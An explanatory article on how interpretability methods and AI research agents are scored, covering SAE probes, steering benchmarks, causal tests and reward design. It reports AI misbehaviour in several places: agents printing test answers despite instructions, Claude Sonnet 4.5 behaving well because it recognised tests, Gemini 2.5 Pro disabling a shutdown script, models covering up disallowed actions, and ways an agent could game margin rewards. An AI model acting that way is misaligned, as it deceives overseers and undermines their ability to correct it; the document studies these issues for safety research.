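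The noise in the metric matters more here than the number of candidates searched. Going from 10 candidates to 2,500 raises the expected luck in the winning score from 1.5 standard deviations to 3.5, but TPP is about ten times as noisy as sae-probes. Averaging *n* scores reduces the noise only by a factor of √*n*, so TPP would need about 110 scores per candidate to match the precision of one sae-probes score. Scoring only the winner again with new random seeds takes much less compute. The second score doesn't include the luck that made that candidate the winner, as long as the agent does not use the score to continue the search.

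Luck is unlikely to explain most of Claude's gain. At 20 minutes per SAE, one GPU can train about 100 in a day and a half, and the best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For luck alone to raise F1 by 0.09, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.036, which seems too large for a score averaged over thousands of latents. A co-author of the Gemini paper warned in a comment on Chanin's post that many gains from automated research may be noise, and Chanin agreed that some of his probably were. But the failure on language models looks more like overfitting to the artificial data than noise, and new random seeds would not reveal such overfitting.

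### Scores outside the search

Rescoring also cannot reveal whether an agent has memorised the answers to the tests. For *Agentic-imodels*, the search for statistical models that a language model can read, Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests and held back 157 to check for this. The search used the other 43 and produced 467 models over nine runs. Some models scored well on those 43 tests but much worse on the held-back ones, and many of these models printed the answers to the 43, although the instructions had forbidden it.

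Most of the models did generalise. The correlation between the two scores was 0.65, but Singh and colleagues calculated it after excluding the models whose scores had dropped sharply, which makes the agreement look better than it was. Stronger evidence comes from a task that the search never optimised. In this task, AI agents analyse 13 datasets and a language model compares their work with expert analyses. Giving four agents access to ten of the new models raised their scores by 8% to 73%. Using the same wording to recommend established packages of interpretable models instead changed the scores by less than 4%. The new models describe tables of data, not neural networks, so the result shows only that optimising an interpretability score can produce something useful even when parts of the search game the score.

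The held-back questions may still miss differences between a model's printed form and its actual predictions. In eight of the ten models, the agent designed the printed form separately from the part that makes the predictions. One of them predicts with bent lines but prints a single slope for each input. A reader can calculate correctly from the printed equation and still be wrong about what the model predicts, and the tests detect this only if they include a case where the equation and the model clearly differ.

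For AlphaEvolve's probes, the main comparison included jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, which the search had left out of its score. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each probe missed:

| Type of attack | Attention probe | AlphaEvolve's final probe | Part of the search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in long prompts | 87.9 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 11.3 | No |
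| Newly generated jailbreaks | 43.4 | 27.6 | No |

The final probe was far better on long prompts and missed fewer of the new jailbreaks, but it missed almost five times as many of the known ones, which the search score alone could not have shown. An earlier design from the same search missed 42% of the known jailbreaks. The final probe may have missed more of them partly because its threshold was stricter, since it also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary short prompts.

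The search used some of the long-prompt data that the paper otherwise reserved for testing, so the improvement on long prompts is not a fully independent result either. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the new designs also did well on another model with different data. On that model, though, they only matched the attention probe, with a typical AUROC of 0.930 against 0.933. So the designs work elsewhere, but their advantage seems limited to cases like the one they were built for, where the prompts in use are much longer than those in training.

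Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small search and tracking several metrics that it does not optimise. If those metrics lag behind the search score, the researchers find out why and repair the evaluation before running a larger search. They warn that this takes considerable work, even when the search runs without supervision.

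## Do interpretability methods beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

AlphaEvolve searched for probes that catch more cyberattacks, and such a probe is useful even if nobody understands it. Lower reconstruction error is useful only as a means to something else. Many practical tasks also have answers that a computer can check.

Such tasks can also test whether an interpretability tool has found anything real. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) argues that if SAEs help people understand models, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. The test must compare SAEs with simpler methods, because a success that any method would achieve is not evidence for SAEs.

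### SAE probes on 113 datasets

There was good reason to expect SAEs to help with probing. A probe on raw activations can use thousands of dimensions, so it may fit noise when examples are few or mislabelled. If an SAE's latents match concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them is less likely to do so.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text. The SAE probes used sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents. The ordinary methods, which ranged from a linear probe to small neural networks, used the raw activations, and the researchers tuned each one over ten settings.

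With so many probes, some SAE probe would beat the others on the test data by luck. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who must choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, the practitioner picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, and only that method's test score counts. The team ran this procedure first with the ordinary methods alone and then with SAE probes added, an arrangement they call a "quiver of arrows". Adding SAE probes can lower the result, since one may win on the validation data by chance.

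| Condition | What the team varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight loss on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
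| Shifted data | Texts translated or reworded, on eight datasets | Often worse than a linear probe |

In the last two conditions, the validation data does not resemble the test data, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe.

One failure on the shifted data came in a task to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English texts but 0.64 on the team's French translations. The team then tried the phrase in other languages and found that the latent responded most to English and not at all to French, though a reader who trusted the label would have expected it to detect the French phrase too.

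These results do not prove that the latents are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They also call probing a proxy, though a better one than reconstruction error.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training data, and expected a probe built on a few interpretable SAE latents to generalise better than ordinary linear probes. The linear probes did better and also needed little compute. The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The two studies are not fully independent because they share some researchers, but those researchers had worked on improving SAEs and had reason to hope that SAEs would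 do well.

### How a weak baseline produces a win

An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used one dataset. Its SAE probes took each latent's highest value over all the tokens in the text, and its ordinary probe did the same with each raw dimension. This put the ordinary probe at a disadvantage, because a single raw dimension usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value carries little information.

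Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary probes in three setups. When both read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the SAE probes could read the whole text, they won on 19.6%. The team then added an attention probe, the kind that AlphaEvolve started from, to the ordinary methods and let both sides choose between reading one token and reading all of them. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The whole-text comparisons used 60 datasets, so the SAE win count fell from about 12 to about 5.

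The team also used SAEs to inspect datasets, and again a simpler method found the same patterns. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one latent's activations seemed to conflict with many of the labels. A vote among three language models marked 25% of the labels as wrong. The team later found that an ordinary linear probe flagged the same kind of sentence. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation separated human text from AI text, because the AI text more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe revealed that too, once the team looked at which tokens activated it most.

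*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team was repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that each improvement disappeared once they found a strong baseline. One advantage remained on the mislabelled sentences, where the classifier using a single latent was considerably more accurate about grammar than the ordinary probe. This is probably because a classifier with one latent has little capacity to learn the labelling errors, which the ordinary probe had learned. Over all the sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate.

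### AxBench and the choice of latents

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to steering. It covered two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of SAE latents. The competing methods were trained on 144 labelled texts per concept, and each set of texts cost less than a cent to build. The detection test included near misses, which were texts that used a related word in another sense.

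In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the experimenters steered it towards a concept. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (*c*), whether it addressed the instruction (*i*) and whether it was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

*score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)*

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any mark is 0, the whole score is 0. This prevents a method from scoring well by steering the model so strongly that it repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" without answering the question.

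Prompting the model to include the concept steered it better than every other method, and finetuning came second. One of the simplest methods was among the best at detection. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the difference as the direction. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns a single direction from labelled texts, and it did well at both tasks, so the results are evidence against SAEs more than against working with activations in general.

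The design may have put SAEs at a disadvantage. The competing methods learned each concept from labelled examples, while the SAE had only a latent with an automatic label. That label might be wrong, and a latent that detects a concept may not be able to make the model produce it.

Conmy and Nanda had encountered the second problem in early experiments at Google DeepMind. They had a steering vector that made GPT-2 XL write angry text, and they replaced it with a single SAE latent for anger. The latent produced more anger for the same damage to the model's predictions. They then tried the same approach with a wedding vector. A combination of hand-picked latents with sensible meanings steered much worse than the original vector, and some of the latents that mattered were active on the prompt "I do not talk about weddings constantly".

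*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad et al., 2025) offers a general reply to AxBench. It distinguishes latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that make the model express it in the output, and finds that few do both. When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with little effect on the output, SAEs became competitive with steering methods trained on labelled data.

Later work supports their diagnosis. Researchers often rank latents by how strongly their activity correlates with a behaviour, then steer with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this practice across several methods and tasks and found it suboptimal. Latents whose directions resembled a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that feature splitting had spread the concept over several latents and the ranking had missed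 some.

AI agents also struggle to choose SAE latents. In Tan and colleagues' SAEScientist-Bench results, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on steering for the real-estate concept, but two other models, Kimi and Sol, found latents that worked. On Spanish, Opus 5 found a latent with some effect, while most agents scored zero. The agents on each task searched the same dictionary, so some of the apparent weakness of SAEs comes from agents choosing poor latents.

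Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose SAE latents and relabel them. On AxBench, SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains only a small number of added weights. When they used only the parts of their procedure that rely on interpretability, the chosen latents still had surprisingly strong causal effects that matched their labels.

This is an important correction to AxBench, because a dictionary that contains good steering directions has learned something about the model. But SAEs were attractive mainly because they need no labels, and choosing latents with labelled data loses that advantage. Finetuning methods such as LoRA also ranked below prompting on AxBench, and prompting is still the best way to get the model to write about a given concept.

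### Concepts nobody has named

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that the negative results on probing and steering arise because both tasks start from a concept that a person has already chosen. A researcher who knows the concept can collect examples of it and train a probe. This isn't possible when the researcher is still looking for the concept, such as an unsuspected property of a text that biases a model's decisions, or details in medical notes that predict a patient's health. A list of sparse autoencoder latents that activate differently on two groups of texts can suggest answers.

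The DeepMind researchers who gave up most of their SAE work agree with much of this. They credit SAEs with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a hidden goal from a model.

Methods used for discovery still need to be compared with a baseline, as the mislabelled sentences and the full stops showed. Kantamneni and colleagues see one advantage in principle for SAEs. A researcher can examine the several latents in an SAE probe separately, whereas an ordinary probe yields a single direction that mixes everything useful for the task. Rewarding an agent for discovery is harder than rewarding it for detection, because the evaluator would need either to know in advance what there was to find or to check each finding afterwards.

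### Where internal methods have won

Interpretability methods had their clearest win when a black-box test stopped working. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector.

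SAEs have beaten simpler methods on some narrower tasks. In one experiment, researchers with little labelled data wanted to stop a model from using regular expressions (a notation for searching text) when it wrote code. Switching off SAE latents worked better than the baselines.

Probes have needed less compute than competing methods, as in detecting high-stakes requests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking.

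*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a newer method that turns activations into text. It trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases where the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. AI agents that used the descriptions also beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

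The reward in that training was reconstruction error, which is a poor guide to the quality of SAE latents, yet the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Reconstruction error may have worked better here because the information had to pass through ordinary language, which the copies could already use. However, the reward does not require the descriptions to be true, and the team checked its audit findings with other methods.

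In most of these wins, the interpretability method used information that the model's output did not reveal, or cost less than black-box monitoring could. Several also used the simplest tools available for examining the model's internals.

### What a task score would teach an agent

An agent whose reward is its raw score on a practical task should use whatever method works best, which on most of the tasks above would be a prompt or an ordinary probe. For example, an agent assigned to improve SAEs for detecting harmful prompts would earn the most reward by abandoning SAEs.

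Nanda and colleagues would see nothing wrong with that, and they start with simple methods themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, so they began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. They added a sentence saying that the shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. They never examined its activations. A raw task score would also reward an agent for using simple methods, but it would not produce better interpretability tools.

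The designer could instead reward the margin over a simpler method:

*reward = score of the agent's method − score of the baseline*

Under a margin reward, a plain probe receives nothing. But weakening the baseline by 0.05 raises the reward as much as improving the method by 0.05, and is usually easier. An agent can do this without openly cheating. The pooling of raw dimensions looked like a fair comparison until a deliberate search found a better baseline. Judged by win rates, an agent that stopped at 19.6% would have received more than twice the reward of one that went on to find the attention probe. Kantamneni and colleagues recommend putting equal effort into the method and the baseline, but a margin reward gives an agent a reason to put less into the baseline.

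The evaluator can remove part of this problem by controlling the baselines. Based on the quiver of arrows approach, a suitable reward might be the gain from adding the agent's method to a fixed set of well-tuned alternatives and using validation data to choose among them. The set would have to be strong from the start, and the evaluator would have to add any better baseline found later.

An agent could get any of these rewards without explaining anything. It could pass even the strictest comparison with a detector that nobody can interpret. If it instead correctly explained why an ordinary probe works, it would get no reward, because the explanation would not make the probe more accurate.

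### Does it matter if nobody understands the detector?

Nanda and colleagues think interpretability should be judged mainly by what it achieves. They want each project to have a goal that matters for safety and a proxy task, which is a measurable stand-in for that goal that researchers can attempt on today's models. They came to this view partly because they regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in SAEs. They felt this work had taught them little about whether SAEs were useful, and they learned far more from tests on practical tasks.

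They know that such tasks are vulnerable to Goodhart's law. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception. They recommend that researchers keep trying to break their own proxy and replace it when it stops tracking the goal. A person can do that in the middle of a project, but an agent rewarded for its score on the proxy has no reason to.

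Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that simpler methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

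Any reward based on a white-box method's margin over a black-box baseline depends on the model being tested, because the baseline's performance changes from model to model. A white-box method that loses on this year's model could win on the next one without any improvement, so an agent rewarded only on current models might discard it too early.

Lindsey's other reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate incidents in which models broke into real systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A detector can flag an incident, but investigators want to know what caused it, so even a programme devoted to practical results needs explanations.

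Critics of the pragmatic turn think understanding should remain the aim. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program run step by step. Without one, a programmer prints a few values at a time and can be misled for a long while. Gao also argues that future AI systems will probably differ from present ones. Someone who fixed a program by changing settings until it worked cannot tell when it will break again. Knowing why an alignment method works gives researchers a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

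The "living room" latent is a small example. Researchers could not have anticipated its failure on French from its score on English text, but they could have if they had known that it responded mainly to the English phrase. They learned this only after the probe had failed, so the example mainly shows how understanding a latent could help.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects to the scoring itself. It argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources and has to compete with black-box methods that need fewer, so the research that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". The effect would be stronger in an agent trained on the comparison, because training would remove every habit that didn't help it beat the black-box methods.

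One commenter on Gao's essay objects that full understanding may be impossible because a model contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter adds that a less complete understanding is hard to distinguish from what the pragmatists already want. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the possible benefit makes it worth trying.

The two positions agree more on what to measure than on what to aim for. Nanda and colleagues say that a proxy task can test understanding by having a researcher derive a surprising prediction from an explanation and check it. Such a task meets the working standard of predicting behaviour on new inputs, but a detector's accuracy does not.

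They also report that Lindsey's team uses objective tasks mostly as a final check and finds them less helpful for guiding the research. Its members follow their curiosity until they think they understand what is going on, and then often turn the insight into a task. They use the score to confirm an explanation they have already reached by other means. If the score were a training reward, it would also shape the exploration, because an agent would learn to skip any question whose answer did not raise the score.

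## Can causal tests or agreement with experts score an explanation?

A practical task rewards a detector or an edit that works, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. To score an explanation, an evaluator can test it with experiments on the model or compare it with one that human experts have published. Most of either process can be automated.

### Patching and faithfulness

Most causal tests use activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on one prompt, replaces the output of some component with the value it had on another prompt, and sees how the answer changes.

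Take again the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Suppose a researcher claims that a small circuit solves this task. The experimenter leaves the circuit alone and patches everything else with activations from a similar sentence about other people. Let *m* be how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John" as the next word. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, define

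*faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))*

where *m*(model) comes from the untouched model and *m*(empty) from a run with every component patched. If these are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit alone gives 3.3, then faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8.

The easiest way to raise this score is to add components. A circuit that contains the whole model has a faithfulness of exactly 1 and explains nothing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) also notes this problem. MIB therefore has each method propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. One of its two summary scores is the area between this curve and a perfect 1, so lower is better. A method that recovered nothing until it included more than half of the model would score about 0.75. The metric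 clearly passes the test of a randomised control, since random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best methods scored 0.03 or less on sentences like the one about Mary and on arithmetic.

Its agreement with known answers is less certain. Patching connections one at a time gave the best score on the Mary task in GPT-2, at 0.02. But when Mueller and colleagues tried this method on a small model whose true circuit they knew, its ranking of connections had an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking. The comparison between the two results is rough because the models differ and the method is so slow that the team ran it on fewer examples. But testing connections one at a time can also miss what several of them do together.

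The score also depends on the patching procedure. Miller and colleagues list six choices experimenters must make, such as whether to patch whole components or single connections, and which replacement values to use. No two of the seven earlier papers they compared had made the same choices. These choices change what the circuit has to do. For example, activations from a similar sentence still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. If the experimenter sets the other components to zero instead, the circuit may have to handle the grammar as well.

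Even the formula varies. An older version divides *m*(circuit) by *m*(model), which would give the circuit described above a score of 83% instead of 80%, and an empty circuit 13% instead of 0. An agent that could choose the procedure could try many and report the highest score, so the evaluator has to fix the procedure in advance, as MIB does.

### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness test checks which components matter, but an explanation should also describe what they do. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests claims about what components do.

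Suppose a network reads three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is above 3. A researcher claims that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B does the same for the second, and component C is irrelevant. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the claim about A is right, replacing A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second should not change the answer. Replacing C's activation with one from any other input should not change it either. Causal scrubbing makes as many of the swaps permitted by the explanation as possible, choosing the replacements at random, and measures how much the network's performance drops. If A instead checked whether the first number was above 6, swapping a 5 for an 8 would change A's output, and performance would probably drop.

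An explanation that permits no swaps cannot fail this test. If a researcher claims that every component depends on every detail of the input, the only permitted replacement is the activation already there, so the score is perfect. Redwood Research suggests starting from a broad claim and making it more specific while watching the score, which works for a researcher who wants a specific explanation. An agent rewarded only for the score would maximize its reward by keeping the broad claim.

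Redwood Research also acknowledges that the method cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis, because it tests only whether a component treats two inputs alike. For example, the claim that A signals numbers of 3 or below has A's meaning backwards, but it permits the same swaps as the original claim.

### Many explanations for one network

Passing a causal test would be strong evidence for an explanation if no other explanation could pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether only one explanation could pass, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

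The team ran every possible sub-network by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two different algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the steps of each. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 possible mappings in all.

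The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when the network had to learn several logic gates at once, so spare capacity may be part of the cause. A language model that performs thousands of tasks might have less of it. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

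It is debatable whether it matters that two different circuits can both get a perfect score. By the working standard, two explanations are equally good if they predict the same behaviour and the same effects of interventions, even if they describe the network differently. But circuits that contain different neurons suggest different predictions about what happens when someone switches off one of those neurons in the full network, and running each circuit by itself doesn't test those predictions. An agent that gets a perfect score for the first circuit it finds has no reason to look for another and design an experiment to decide between them.

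### Mappings that are too flexible

A researcher can propose an algorithm instead of looking for a circuit, then test whether the network follows it. Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding 17 and 25 by carrying the one. If the researcher replaces that carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher then picks out the part of the network's activations that is supposed to hold the carry and replaces it with the same part from 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, it agrees with the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two agree.

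Distributed alignment search (DAS) locates a variable like the carry by training a rotation of the activations so that a few of the rotated directions hold the variable. It was the best method in MIB. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS reached 93% at its best layer for the position of the right answer in simple multiple-choice questions, compared with 84% for a selection of the model's ordinary dimensions and 65% for a selection of SAE latents.

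A rotation can find only variables that lie along straight directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) considers mappings that can be any reversible function. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task then perfectly matches any network that solves it. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough mapping can then work like a lookup table, recognising which inputs the swapped pieces came from and producing an activation that leads to the required answer.

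Experiments show that such a mapping can be learned from limited data, which the theorem does not guarantee. Sutter and colleagues trained a small reversible network as the mapping and tested it on held-out sentences like the Mary and John example. Its accuracy was close to 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A linear mapping came close to that accuracy only on a fully trained model.

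Large probes caused the same problem when they learned random tags, but this test uses interventions, which people often regard as the remedy for misleading probes. Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem but misses any variable the model stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these risks.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved the scores for locating variables in a contest based on MIB. Some of that gain may come from better features and some from more flexible mappings. Running the same method on an untrained copy of the model would help separate the two.

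### Benchmarks with known answers

MIB makes results comparable by fixing the models, tasks and replacement prompts, and it keeps a private test set with names that do not appear in the public data. But nobody knows the true mechanism in most of its models, so a low score is hard to interpret. On the carry variable, all methods were at chance in Gemma-2-2B, and the best reached 65% in Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have this variable, or may store it non-linearly. If the variable doesn't exist, an agent that correctly said so would score no better than one that had failed to find it. For locating variables, MIB also drops every example that the model gets wrong, so an explanation gets no credit for predicting the model's mistakes.

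Researchers can remove this ambiguity by building the network from a known algorithm. A tool called Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Unlike a trained model, the compiled network has mostly zero weights and activations, and none of its features share dimensions.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits while keeping more natural weights. During training, they swapped activations in the parts assigned to each step of the algorithm and penalised the network if its output differed from the algorithm's. An earlier version of this training used only that penalty, so the network could do some of the computation in its unassigned parts. To prevent this, they also swapped activations in those parts and penalised any change in the output.

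Because the correct circuits in InterpBench models are known, the benchmark can rank tools that earlier comparisons could not separate. One circuit-finding method, ACDC, clearly beat another, node subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004). But each model does one task, has too few features for superposition, and is trained to suppress any contribution from outside the intended circuit. An agent could therefore do well on InterpBench and still fail to explain a real model with backup mechanisms and overlapping features.

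### Agreement with published explanations

For real models, the closest thing to an answer key is the conclusions of human researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines how well those conclusions work for scoring an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of a known circuit and had to work out what each one does. It could patch activations, translate intermediate activations into predicted words, and inspect the earlier words used by an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. It wrote its own test prompts, revised its hypotheses over four or five rounds per component, and then grouped components with similar roles.

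The tasks came from six published analyses. Two covered the Mary and John task in different models, and the others covered comparing years, completing acronyms, naming the colours of objects, and tracking which object is in which box. The circuits had 8 to 64 components. GPT-5 judged which expert description each of the agent's explanations matched.

The agent seemed competitive with the experts, although it did not match them consistently. A much simpler system, in which Claude wrote its explanations in one pass from a fixed set of experimental results, also seemed competitive. The comparison turned out to be misleading for several reasons.

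The experts were not always right. One paper labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In the agent's experiments on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent scored on agreement with experts would lose points for describing this head more accurately than the paper did.

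The score also ignored how the agent reached its answer. On the Mary and John task, the agent wrote prompts about talking instead of giving, to test whether a head responded only to giving. The one-pass system could not run such a test, but it received the same credit for a correct guess.

Claude also knew some of the answers already. Without running any experiments, it listed the heads in the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary and John task by number and described their roles. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and still made mistakes, so its memory was easy to overlook. One hint was the term "name mover", which comes from the original paper and appeared in an explanation from the one-pass system. For the task about boxes, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

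To see how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy stayed steady until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply. Memory alone would not have produced that drop, so Claude was using the evidence. The steady accuracy before the drop could reflect either memory or an ability to find the pattern despite the noise.

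The paper also proposes a test that needs no experts. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers made this exchange for every pair of heads in a circuit, once for the weights that determine where a head looks and once for those that determine what it passes on. The average change in predictions is the distance between the two heads. They then scored each grouping with the silhouette, which for one head is

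*s = (b − a) / max(a, b)*

where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups.

| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent (average) | One-pass system (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
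| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Random groups did worst on every task, as expected. Even the experts' groups scored far below 1, so either the members of each group are only loosely related or the distance is a crude measure of function. The results also varied between runs. For acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, almost twice the experts' score, but the agent's average across runs was slightly negative.

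*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* presents the test as a proof of concept, and the test would make a poor reward by itself. It scores the groups but not the descriptions, so an agent could describe every group wrongly without lowering its score. The agent could also measure the distances itself and sort the heads by them, without working out what the heads do.

### Matching an expert's latent

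SAEScientist-Bench combines an expert reference with causal tests. As described earlier, an agent searches 131,072 latents for the one that best represents each of 20 concepts. Tan and colleagues average three scores:

*Rank = 200 rₑ / (r + rₑ)*

*Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)*

*Steering = 100 × max(0, (T − T₀) / 4)*

To get *r*, they sort all the latents by how strongly each responds to texts about the concept and take the chosen latent's average position. The expert's latent has position *rₑ*. The AUROC measures how well the latent separates texts about the concept from near misses and unrelated texts. *T* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the steered output expresses the concept. *T₀* is the rating without steering or with a random direction, whichever is higher.

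The best selectivity score by an agent, 92.91, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965, and the experts' score of 98.92 corresponds to about 0.995. The best agent's steering score of 31.47 means a gain of about 1.3 points on the rating scale, compared with about 2.3 points for the experts' score of 57.75.

The results for Portuguese show how the three scores can diverge:

| Latent chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
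|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.97 | 100 | 88.8 | 64.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.08 | 41.7 | 0 | 13.9 |

Sol's latent perfectly separated Portuguese from everything else, but its rank score of 3.97 means its average position was about 49 times as far down the list as the expert's. Tan and colleagues conclude that it responds too weakly to be a primary representation of Portuguese. Yet it steered the model slightly better than the expert's latent did. Asked for a four-line poem, the model wrote four lines in Portuguese when steered with Sol's latent and six with the expert's. Sol's choice looks about as good as the expert's for predicting and controlling the model, and much of the 31-point gap between them comes from its difference from the reference.

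Opus 5's low score reflects a real error. It designed a good experiment but misread the English control, as described earlier. On another task, it used its controls well. It found a latent that responded to sentences about cats (32.92), tested it on "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54), concluded that it detected the letters "cat", and rejected it. GLM-5.2 also designed a good experiment and misread the result. While looking for a latent for clinical symptoms, it measured a response of 70.25 to a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, called the response negligible, and submitted the latent.

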